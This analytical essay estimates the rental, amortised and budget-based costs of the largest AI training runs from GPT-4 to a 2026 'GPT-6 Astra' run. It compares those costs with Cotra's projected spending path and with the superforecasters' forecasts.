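Treating the third quarter as typical is riskier. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computation. Its revenue was about $11.6 billion, so it spent about $5.6 billion on computation, some $4.4 billion less than in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but bought $5 billion worth at short notice because its customers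 wanted more than it had. That capacity cost significantly more than multiyear commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

Much of the increase was probably spent on serving customers at unusually high prices. If so, taking 66 percent of $40 billion would overstate research spending, so the table includes two lower starting points. The columns use the shares of research spending that Denain and Wu found went to final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

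| Yearly research computation | 9.6% (OpenAI) | 12.3% (Z.ai) | 22.6% (MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11.9 billion: first half of 2026, doubled | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $19.1 billion: 66% of $29 billion for 2026 | $1.8 billion | $2.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| $26.4 billion: 66% of $40 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $6.0 billion |

(The $29 billion for 2026 assumes that the fourth quarter costs as much as the third.)

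The right-hand column is the least convincing. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only place its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out that cost lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. Denain and Wu also expected frontier companies to have lower shares than their followers, which can learn from them which ideas work and skip many experiments. This argument is weak, since MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but it suggests that Anthropic's share is closer to the lower ones on the left of the table.

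These amounts cover all the final runs in a year, and the largest run accounts for only a share of them. The best precedent for that share is GPT-4.5, which cost about $390 million, or 78 percent of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. Anthropic sells four tiers of model (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), and if it divided its spending equally among them, the largest run would account for 25 percent. Applying these two shares to the middle of the table gives a cost of **$0.6 billion to $1.8 billion** for the largest run. Taking 25 percent of the table's lowest amount and 78 percent of its highest widens the range to $0.3 billion to $4.7 billion.

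### How much the clusters could hold

Anthropic's known clusters make the upper end of that range look unlikely. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month, through May 2029, for capacity in xAI's two Memphis clusters. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. A run that occupied all of this capacity for three months would cost $3.75 billion.

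The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, gives a similar figure. Epoch AI puts its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100s and its capital cost at $35 billion. Using the whole site for ninety days would take 1.5 billion H100-hours, or $3.0 billion at $2 an hour.

Anthropic is unlikely to have given either cluster entirely to one model for so long. It treats its computing power as a single pool for all uses, and it has said that customer demand "exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026, the company earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. An extra dollar spent on serving them might have earned less than that average, but a bigger training run clearly meant giving up sales. Using a third of either cluster for three months would cost $1.0 billion to $1.25 billion, well within the range from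 the accounts.

The budget method can also check the estimate for Astra. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the 2024 shares still held, 74 percent of this would go to research, and 9.6 percent of the research spending, or $3.5 billion, would go to final runs. If Astra accounted for 78 percent of the spending on final runs, it would have cost $2.8 billion, which is 2.6 times the central cluster estimate and above its 80 percent interval.

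The most likely explanation is that OpenAI now spends a smaller share of its computation budget on final runs. Its total spending on computation rose about sevenfold between 2024 and 2026, whereas the central estimate for its largest run rose less than threefold. A company with seven times as much money won't necessarily spend the same fraction of it on final runs, particularly if it has more customers and experiments to pay for. But the budget could also mean that Astra's run lasted longer than 104 days, or that OpenAI did much of the training on other machines. The cluster estimate of $1.1 billion is the better central figure because it starts from a disclosed number of GPUs. However, the budget makes the upper half of that estimate's range more plausible than the lower half, and the upper half includes the $1.3–1.4 billion projected for 2026.

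### The $10 billion forecast

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected much more expensive runs by now. *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (Shibu, 2024) reported in July 2024 that he put the usual cost of training a model at about $100 million and said that some models then in training cost "more like a billion". In the same podcast interview, with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he predicted that costs would reach $10 billion and then $100 billion, according to ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?*.

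In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei guessed that training runs cost around $1 billion at the time and would cost a few billion in 2025, according to a summary by the Marketing AI Institute. He thought the cost might pass $10 billion in 2026.

| Year | Amodei in November 2024 | Most expensive run with an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Around $1 billion | $390 million (GPT-4.5) |
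| 2025 | A few billion dollars | $490 million (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | More than $10 billion | $1.1 billion (GPT-6 Astra) |

The forecast was too high by a factor of two to three for the year he made it, and by a factor of about nine for 2026. Uncertainty in the estimates could explain the first gap but not the 2026 gap, because even the table's high case for Astra is less than a third of $10 billion.

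An unknown run could have cost more, but Anthropic is unlikely to have spent $10 billion on one. That sum equals its entire computation bill for the third quarter, and about four-fifths of what it would have spent on research computation in the first nine months of the year if research made up 66 percent of the bill. OpenAI could more easily have paid for a $10 billion run, which would take a fifth of its planned spending, but Brockman described Astra as the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which makes a run that size unlikely. At the table's middle price, a $10 billion run would need 2.8 billion chip-hours, or more than two years on 150,000 GPUs.

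Amodei's forecasts may have counted more than the final training run. If he included experiments, the median factor of 2.2 from Cottier and colleagues would raise the cost of GPT-4.5 to about $860 million, close to his figure for 2024, but would raise the cost of Astra only to $2.4 billion. The capital cost of Astra's cluster, $7.6 billion to $11.4 billion, is much closer to his figure for 2026. He did move from runs to hardware in the same answer, since his $100 billion for 2027 was for building clusters. But he described the earlier figures as the cost of training a model, and on that reading they were wrong.

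Amodei's statements did not describe Anthropic's ordinary releases either. In March 2025 the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduces. The statements can both be true, because Amodei had been talking about the most expensive runs and Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. But applying his "around a billion" to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have overstated its cost by a factor of 20 or more.

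He was closer to the truth about the companies' total spending. Anthropic alone was spending $40 billion a year on computation by the autumn of 2026. The companies spread that money over experiments, serving customers and internal use instead of concentrating it in a few enormous runs. Epoch AI's more modest forecast of a larger run for GPT-6 fits OpenAI's account of Astra.

### Where one run ends

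All these estimates assume that a model has one final training run with a beginning and an end. This was roughly true of pretraining, in which a developer chose a dataset, trained on it for about three months and stopped. But reinforcement learning can continue for as long as the developer has useful problems to train the model on. For example, a developer can release a version in March, keep training it, and release a better one in June under a new number. Both versions share the same pretrained network, and the later one may also include all of the earlier one's reinforcement learning.

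Suppose a developer spends $800 million on pretraining and then $300 million on reinforcement learning before each of three releases, with each stage continuing from the last. The developer has spent $1.7 billion in total, but the cost attributed to each model depends on the accounting rule.

| Rule | First release | Second release | Third release | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only new computation | $1.1 billion | $300 million | $300 million | $1.7 billion |
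| Divide the pretraining equally | $567 million | $567 million | $567 million | $1.7 billion |
| Count everything the model contains | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $4.2 billion |

The third release costs $300 million or $1.7 billion, depending on the counting rule. Denain and Wu follow the first rule, counting a base model's computation only once when a company also released a further-trained version. This gives the correct total for a company's yearly spending. Only the last rule shows how much computation it took to make a model that good, but its figures can't be added together without counting the same computation more than once.

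Leaving reinforcement learning out of a training estimate made little difference until recently. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024 and early 2025, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1 and 30 percent as much computation as training the base model. Even at 30 percent, an estimate without reinforcement learning would have missed less than a quarter of the total FLOP, though a larger share of the cost, because reinforcement learning uses less of the chips' capacity. If pretraining and reinforcement learning take equal chip time, as xAI's description of Grok 4 suggests, leaving out reinforcement learning halves the estimated computing cost.

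For example, the estimate of $1.1 billion for Astra covers the whole model if OpenAI used the 100,000 GPUs both to pretrain a new network and to do the reinforcement learning. If the network already existed, the estimate leaves out its cost, and the whole model could have cost several hundred million dollars more.

A cost estimate also depends on which machines are counted as part of the run. A developer can generate the attempts for reinforcement learning on chips far from the main cluster, including chips that serve customers at busier times of day. Axios reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Running those other models also requires chips. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he did not say whether he meant training, testing or both. An estimate that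 multiplies 100,000 GPUs by the number of days would miss any of this work that OpenAI did on other chips.

A training run counts as "final" only if the developer releases the resulting model. If OpenAI had trained Astra but never released it, the same chip-hours would count as research spending under Denain and Wu's method, and the share for final runs would be lower even though the training was the same. Cotra's projection avoids this problem by including unreleased runs, but it requires a completion date, which is harder to give for a model whose training never quite stopped. For the closed models of 2026, the most workable rule is to count pretraining and all reinforcement learning up to the first release, and to date the run to the end of that training.

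## The estimates against the projected path

The table below compares the estimates with Cotra's path. It uses only rental cost, the measure closest to her definition, and converts each central estimate to 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose about 18 percent from 2020 to 2023, 21 percent by 2024 and 24 percent by 2025, and the 2026 conversion uses an assumed 28 percent. The table treats Stanford HAI's inflation-adjusted figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as 2023 dollars.

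The projected path rises from $80 million at the end of 2021 to $1 billion in mid-2025, then grows more slowly. The ratio is a training run's estimated cost in 2020 dollars divided by the projected cost on the date the run ended.

| Run | Training ended | Low | Central | High | Central in 2020 dollars | Projected path | Ratio (low to high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | $43 million | $78 million | $123 million | $66 million | $125 million | 0.53 (0.29–0.83) |
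| Gemini Ultra | About October 2023 | $96 million | $191 million | $382 million | $162 million | $285 million | 0.57 (0.29–1.14) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About May 2024 | $46 million | $62 million | $93 million | $51 million | $450 million | 0.11 (0.08–0.17) |
| GPT-4.5 | September 2024 | $205 million | $390 million | $750 million | $322 million | $560 million | 0.57 (0.30–1.10) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Late 2024 | $4.2 million | $5.6 million | $8.4 million | $4.6 million | $650 million | 0.01 |
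| Grok 3 | About January 2025 | $300 million | $400 million | $600 million | $323 million | $700 million | 0.46 (0.35–0.69) |
| Grok 4 | About June 2025 | $370 million | $490 million | $800 million | $395 million | $1 billion | 0.40 (0.30–0.65) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Summer 2026 (assumed) | $550 million | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $860 million | $1.37 billion | 0.63 (0.31–1.20) |

The ranges for GPT-4.5 and Astra are 80 percent intervals. Most of the others come from setting the uncertain inputs low and then high, so they have no exact probability. Gemini Ultra has no published range for its rental cost, so the table uses a factor of two either way. Grok 4's high value applies if xAI spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. GPT-5 is missing because it has no usable estimate, and it probably took less computation than GPT-4.5 anyway.

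Only the most expensive run of each year tests the projection. Those runs are GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Astra, and their central ratios all lie between 0.40 and 0.63. In each year, then, the largest known runs cost roughly half of what Cotra projected. The individual ranges are wide, so some of this consistency must be luck.

### The verdict for each year

**2022.** GPT-4 cost about half of the $125 million on the projected path. To match that figure, OpenAI would have had to pay $2.59 per A100-hour, well above any of the prices considered for that run. The $100 million in Sam Altman's remark is also below the path, at about $85 million in 2020 dollars. But the other reconstruction of the path, which doubles every six months from AlphaStar's $1 million, had reached only $38 million by August 2022. GPT-4's central estimate is 1.7 times that, and its low estimate is about the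 same.

The public record from earlier years also supports the lower reconstruction. One of the forecasting teams that Hadshar quotes estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $4.6 million to train. A secret run might have cost several times as much, but no publicly known run comes near Cotra's milestones of $20 million in 2020 and $80 million in 2021.

**2023.** Gemini Ultra probably cost less than the projected path on both readings, with ratios of 0.57 on the line and 0.88 on the six-month doubling. The gap on the six-month doubling is much smaller than the uncertainty about what a TPU-hour was worth.

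By 2024 the two versions of the path have nearly converged, so the choice between them makes little difference. GPT-4.5 would have had to cost about $680 million in nominal dollars to match the projection. Its estimated cost distribution puts the probability of that at roughly 14 percent, and the evidence about the Arizona data centre makes it less likely still. If OpenAI had only the first building's 29,000 chips, the run cost $180 million and the ratio of actual to projected cost falls to 0.27.

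**2025.** Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million is about half the projected $1 billion, or 40 percent of it ($395 million) after adjusting for inflation to 2020 dollars. The projection had passed $395 million in the spring of 2024, so spending was about 15 months behind it. To reach $1 billion in 2020 dollars, xAI would have needed about 620 million chip-hours at $2 each. Grok 4 reaches that total only in the least likely scenario, in which reinforcement learning used as many FLOP as pretraining.

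Grok 4 exceeded Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million by about a third. A line drawn to that figure would have been at $155 million in 2023, close to the estimate of $162 million, and at $222 million in 2024, below the estimate of $322 million.

The estimates for 2026 don't settle whether the largest run reached the projected path. Astra's central estimate is below the path, but its distribution gives a little under a 20 percent chance that the run reached it. With the middle values for chips and price, reaching the path would take 169 days of training instead of 104. OpenAI's budget suggests a cost of $2.8 billion, or 1.6 times the path. The range for Anthropic's largest run is $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion, or 0.34 to 1.03 times the path.

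The projection is also for the most expensive run by any developer, and the maximum of several uncertain costs is more likely to be high than any one of them. If three companies each finished a run with Astra's odds of reaching the path, and those odds were independent, the chance that at least one reached it would be about 45 percent. The odds aren't quite independent, since the companies face similar chip prices, but the chance is still high enough that a run that year may have reached the path.

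### The same runs under other measures

Conclusions about the accuracy of Cotra's projection can vary widely depending on the measure used. The table applies each measure to the same five runs, in 2020 dollars, and compares them with the same projected path.

| Run | Amortised cost | Rental cost | Rental cost with experiments | Purchase price of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
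| Gemini Ultra | 0.09 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No estimate | 0.63 | 1.4 | 4.3–6.5 |

(The fourth column multiplies the rental cost by 2.2, the median factor for experiments from Cottier and colleagues. The purchase prices for GPT-4.5 and Astra include data centre buildings.)

Cotra's projection was higher than the amortised cost estimates every year, and was eleven times the estimate for Gemini Ultra. When the cost of experiments is added, most of the runs are slightly above the projected path. Compared with the purchase prices, her projection looks far too low.

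Astral Codex Ten judged Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend, which holds for single runs if a factor of two counts as close. It also credited her with more or less predicting the boom in data centre construction. But that boom is capital spending, which she wasn't forecasting, and a $1 billion run in 2025 would have been possible with a much smaller boom.

Cotra's definition excludes experiments and the full purchase price, which leaves rental and amortised cost. The rental price is harder to settle, because Cotra used a public rate and large companies pay a third to a half of that. At $3.85 an hour, the cloud company Nebius's listed price for H100s before its October 2026 increase, Grok 4 would cost $950 million. Its ratio to the projected path would rise from 0.40 to 0.76, which is still below the path.

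The table leaves the projection at $1 billion rather than applying the discount to it, because Cotra defended that figure partly by what companies such as Google could afford, which concerns money actually paid. Treating the discount as a lower price of computation also avoids counting it twice. There is a case for discounting the projection too, since the trend Cotra extrapolated started from AlphaStar's $1 million, which was also a list-price figure. The projection would then be $330 million to $500 million, with Grok 4's $395 million in the middle of that range.

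### Growth of 2.4 times a year against 1.4

After 2025 the path grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year (1.3 with the slower doubling time). Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of leading runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2023 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. The rental series grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (2.1 to 3.1). The lower ends of both intervals are far above 1.4.

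However, these rates cover different periods. Between the end of 2021 and 2025 the projected line grew by a factor of 2.06 a year, which is just inside the interval for amortised costs and just outside the one for rental costs. The main disagreement is about whether spending would slow after 2025, as Cotra expected.

The cost of the runs in the first table grew somewhat more slowly than the historical trend. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, rental cost in 2020 dollars rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, and the rate from GPT-4 to Astra is the same. The amortised estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 give a higher factor of 2.4 a year, because by 2025 H100 rents had fallen much closer to the cost of owning the chips. The record that Poleg charts has grown by a factor of 2.0 a year since GPT-4's release.

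Only one of the estimates, Astra's, falls clearly after 2025. Its central value is 2.2 times that of Grok 4 about a year earlier, but both estimates are so uncertain that they are consistent with yearly growth by a factor of either 1.4 or 2.4.

If spending does keep growing faster than the path, the date on which it catches up follows from the present gap and the two growth rates:

**years to overtake = ln(path ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(observed growth ÷ projected growth)**

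For Grok 4 and the 2.4-fold trend, the lines would cross ln(1,000 ÷ 395) ÷ ln(2.4 ÷ 1.41), or 1.75, years after the middle of 2025. That would be in the spring of 2027, at about $1.8 billion in 2020 dollars.

| Yearly growth in the largest run | Crossing date, starting from Grok 4 | Crossing date, starting from Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times | Autumn 2026 | Early 2027 |
| 2.4 times | Spring 2027 | Mid-2027 |
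| 2.0 times | Early 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 1.9 times | Summer 2028 | Early 2028 |

So 2027 is a reasonable central guess if the historical trend continues, and 2028 if growth stays at the rate of the recent rental estimates. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, in amortised 2023 dollars. That is about $850 million in 2020 dollars, half of the path's $1.7 billion at that date. Their amortised trend, extended from GPT-4, would overtake the path in early 2028.

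Several things could delay the crossing or prevent it:

- **Run length.** Cottier and colleagues attribute growth of about 1.2 times a year to longer training, and the remaining factor of 2.0 to more expensive hardware. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because a developer that waits can train on better chips with better algorithms. Cost growth would then fall to about 2.0.
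- **The supply of chips.** The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A run that took a constant share of new chips would grow at that rate in computation but more slowly in cost, since each unit of computation gets cheaper.
- **Money.** Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. Its August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.
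- **Competing uses.** Experiments and customers may go on absorbing much of the extra computation.

The last of these seems the most serious. A run at the crossing point would cost about 6 percent of what Anthropic was spending on computation per year by the autumn of 2026, so a large developer could already pay for one. The decision depends on whether training one model is the best use of the chips, as it nearly always was during the period the historical trend comes from.

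### The superforecasters' $35 million

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a directly competing forecast to Cotra's. In it, 31 or 32 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) predicted the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Their median was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million, which Hadshar treats as equivalent to a 90 percent confidence interval. The tournament closed in October 2022, so the superforecasters had two more years of evidence than Cotra.

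GPT-4.5's training run is the largest of those with estimates that finished before the deadline. The question covered unreleased models, so GPT-4.5's release in 2025 doesn't exclude it.

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Amount | Against GPT-4.5's $322 million |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | $35 million | 9.2 times too low |
| Superforecasters, top of range | $70 million | 4.6 times too low |
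| Cotra, line to $1 billion | $700 million | 2.2 times too high |
| Cotra, line to $300 million | $250 million | 1.3 times too low |

(All amounts are treated as 2020 dollars.)

Cotra's central projection was much closer. The other forecast would be closer only if the largest run had cost less than about $155 million, the point at which both are wrong by the same factor. GPT-4.5 would fall just below that on the lowest estimate of its chips, but the central estimate for Gemini Ultra, whose run ended a year earlier, is $162 million. At worst, then, Cotra's projection was about as accurate as the other forecast.

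The superforecasters' estimates look too low by almost any measure. GPT-4.5's amortised cost was about $227 million in 2020 dollars, more than three times the top of their range. At rental prices, GPT-4 had already cost roughly as much as the top of the range, and its training ended two months before the tournament did, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known that at the time.

They mostly took current costs and applied a modest multiplier. The teams that Hadshar quotes argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, but according to the leaked account GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion.

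Extrapolating the trend would have done better. Growth of 2.5 times a year from $10 million in mid-2022 gives about $100 million at the end of 2024, which is still too low but nearly three times the median forecast. This fits the tournament's wider results. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of 38 resolved questions, found that individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while experts in the field had given 24.6 percent.

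The central estimates already show that the longer forecast was too low. It implied that spending would double every 8.4 years after 2024, rising from $35 million to about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5 passed that amount in 2024. Even the most aggressive version, which starts at $70 million and doubles every 6.7 years, doesn't reach $1 billion until 2050.

### Could a secret run have reached the path?

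The estimates cover only publicly known models, while Cotra's projection also includes secret ones. If the largest secret run of 2025 cost two to eight times as much as Grok 4, the multiple she guessed for AlphaStar, it would have cost $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion in 2020 dollars, and her projection would look about right or too low.

The multiple shouldn't carry over unchanged, though, because Cotra was comparing a run in a published paper with the proprietary models behind commercial products. The estimates now cover proprietary models such as GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, so they include most of what she thought the public record was missing. They still omit models that a developer trained but never released, or had not yet released.

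Research budgets are large enough to cover secret runs at the projected cost. A secret run at the cost projected for 2024 would have taken about 15 percent of the roughly $4.5 billion OpenAI spent that year on research computation outside its final training runs. Most of that money went on scaling, synthetic data and basic research, according to *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026).

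Chips are a tighter limit than money. A secret run in 2025 would have had to cost $1.24 billion to match Cotra's figure after inflation. If Astra was OpenAI's first run of any kind on more than 100,000 GPUs, that secret run would have occupied 100,000 H100s for 258 days, or the same number of Blackwells for 146 days at the price assumed for Astra. Either is possible, but it would be strange for OpenAI to use so much of its capacity on a model that it then kept to itself. A secret run at Google is harder to rule out, because Google makes its own chips and discloses little about how it allocates them.

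### How much weight can $1 billion bear?

Cotra's 2025 figure of $1 billion is a round number, and she also gave a more conservative figure of $300 million. Someone choosing between the two would presumably pick $1 billion if they expected a cost above about $550 million, the geometric midpoint. Grok 4's central estimate of $395 million is below that midpoint, so it supports the conservative figure. Its high estimate of $800 million, or $645 million in 2020 dollars, would support the $1 billion figure.

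The missing month matters about as much. If Cotra meant the start of 2025, the path had reached $1.19 billion by the middle of the year, and Grok 4's ratio is 0.33. If she meant the end, the path was at $730 million by then, and the ratio is 0.54. Because her figure is round and has no month, it supports little more than the claim that the projection missed by a factor of two or three. In the summer of 2023, when Hadshar made the same comparison, the most expensive known run had cost less than a tenth of $1 billion.

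## Splitting the compute gap into spending and price-performance

Grok 4 cost less than half of what Cotra projected for the largest run of 2025, yet xAI probably got about as much computation as she expected $1 billion to buy. Both can be true because a dollar bought more computation than she had assumed. Her model multiplies two inputs:

**compute = spending × FLOP per dollar**

Dividing an actual run by the projection for the same date gives three ratios, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

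**log(compute ratio) = log(spending ratio) + log(price-performance ratio)**

This holds for any numbers. It makes the split easy to calculate, but it also means an error in one ratio always causes an error in another.

### What Cotra assumed a dollar would buy

Cotra's model starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and halves the price of computation every two and a half years. Five years is two halvings, so a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. (The model also caps the figure at 10²⁴, but at this rate it wouldn't get there until the late 2070s.)

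The halving time was a compromise between a faster long-term trend and a slower recent one. In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra wrote that chips had improved more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, probably because of diminishing returns, but that the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5. She expected a further one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for deep learning, with a factor of 3 from more efficient communication between parts of the hardware and a factor of 2 from using 8-bit numbers.

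Cotra had little confidence in any of these forecasts. She called the hardware forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report.

### Grok 4 in 2025

The projection for 2025 is $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $490 million, which is 1.02 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The ratios are therefore:

- compute: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10²⁶ = 1.25
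- spending: $490 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.49
- price-performance: 1.02 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁷ = 2.55

In base-10 logarithms, the compute gap of +0.10 is the sum of −0.31 for spending and +0.41 for price-performance. Splitting the gap into percentages would be useless, because the two parts have opposite signs and each is several times larger in magnitude than their sum.

Cotra's projection uses 2020 dollars, so the cost should be converted to 2020 dollars too, which gives $395 million. The conversion lowers the spending ratio and raises the price-performance ratio by the same factor, so the compute gap doesn't change. The FLOP total is disputed, and 3.6 × 10²⁶ is the better figure if xAI gave pretraining and reinforcement learning equal chip time.

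| Grok 4 | Cost | Spending | Price-performance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2025 dollars | $490 million | 0.49 | 2.55 | 1.25 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2020 dollars | $395 million | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, same chip-hours, 2020 dollars | $395 million | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 400 million chip-hours, 2020 dollars | $645 million | 0.65 | 1.4 | 0.90 |

(The ratios are rounded, so some rows don't multiply exactly.)

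The last row, which implies about 400 million chip-hours, is more coherent than the one above it because the lower FLOP total assumes equal chip time. On that reading, Cotra was off by a factor of about 1.5 on both spending and price-performance, and the two errors nearly cancel. In every row, though, xAI spent less than she projected and got more compute per dollar.

It is less clear whether Grok 4 used more computation than projected, even if the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP figure is right. If Cotra's 2025 inputs apply to the start of the year, the projection had reached 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the summer, and the ratio of actual to projected compute is 0.91. If they apply to the end of the year, the ratio is almost 2.

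### GPT-4 in 2022

The model begins in 2025, so a comparison with GPT-4 requires running its price trend backwards.

1. GPT-4's training ended in August 2022, about 2.9 years before the middle of 2025. That is 1.15 halvings, and 4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 2^1.15 is 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.
2. The line from Cotra's $80 million to her $1 billion stood at $125 million in that month, which would have bought 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
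3. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rental estimate of $66 million in 2020 dollars, it got 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

The spending ratio is 0.53, the price-performance ratio is 1.8, and the compute ratio is 0.93. Cotra's projection was close for GPT-4's compute because its two inputs were wrong in opposite directions, each by nearly a factor of two.

That match depends on the choice of spending path. Against the path that doubles every six months, GPT-4's spending ratio is 1.7 and its compute ratio is 3.1. The price-performance ratio stays at 1.8 because it doesn't depend on the spending path.

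The other runs that had the highest estimated cost of their year can be treated in the same way.

| Run | FLOP | FLOP per 2020 dollar | Projected FLOP per dollar | Spending | Price-performance | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.57 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
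| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.40 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 30 percent utilisation | 8 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.63 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 10 percent utilisation | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Some of these rows are much more reliable than others. The FLOP figure for GPT-4.5 comes from multiplying estimated chip-hours by an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, so its price-performance depends mostly on assumptions about OpenAI's efficiency and hourly price. The two rows for Astra differ only in utilisation. If reinforcement learning made up most of that run, OpenAI may have got less computation per dollar than Cotra projected, despite using far better chips.

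Price-performance can be measured on any big run on ordinary hardware, not only the largest. Llama 3.1 405B is a better test than anything in the table because Meta published both its FLOP total and its chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, Meta got 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per 2020 dollar in the spring of 2024, 2.5 times the projection. DeepSeek-V3, which also has disclosed chip-hours, reached 2.1 times the projection. These two ratios are the best evidence that Cotra's figure was too low, and they suggest that Grok 4's ratio of 3.2 is somewhat inflated.

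### Why a dollar bought more

For a run on rented chips,

**FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour**

so there are only a few places to look for an explanation. Cotra's 2020 inputs, a chip at $1 an hour and 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, imply about 10¹⁷ FLOP from each hour on a V100. Meta got 1.2 × 10¹⁸ from each H100-hour, 12 times as much. An H100-hour at $2 cost about 1.65 times as much after inflation, which leaves a 7.4-fold improvement in a period when the model projected a 2.9-fold one.

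Newer chips account for most of the 7.4-fold improvement. Cotra's model already included improvements in chips, but its starting point was wrong because she based it on the price of the V100, which Nvidia had released in 2018 and was about to replace. The A100, which she later described as two to three times as powerful per dollar, came out in 2020, almost immediately after her report.

Discounts for large customers seem to explain more of the excess over the projection than the chips do. At Nebius's 2026 list price of $3.85 an hour, Llama's price-performance ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.3, which suggests that the chips explain fairly little of the excess. The comparison is rough because Meta trained the model two years earlier.

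Higher **utilisation** contributed little. Cotra assumed developers would achieve about a third of a chip's peak speed. OpenAI got 32 to 36 percent for GPT-4, according to the leak, and Meta averaged 35 percent over all the disclosed hours for Llama. Only the Grok 4 estimates imply a large improvement, to 57 percent.

Grok 4's estimated price-performance is 1.7 times Llama's before adjusting for inflation, although their chips have the same peak speed and almost identical hourly prices. The whole difference comes from the computation performed in each chip-hour, and it is probably an error in the estimates unless xAI trained at lower precision, using 8-bit numbers.

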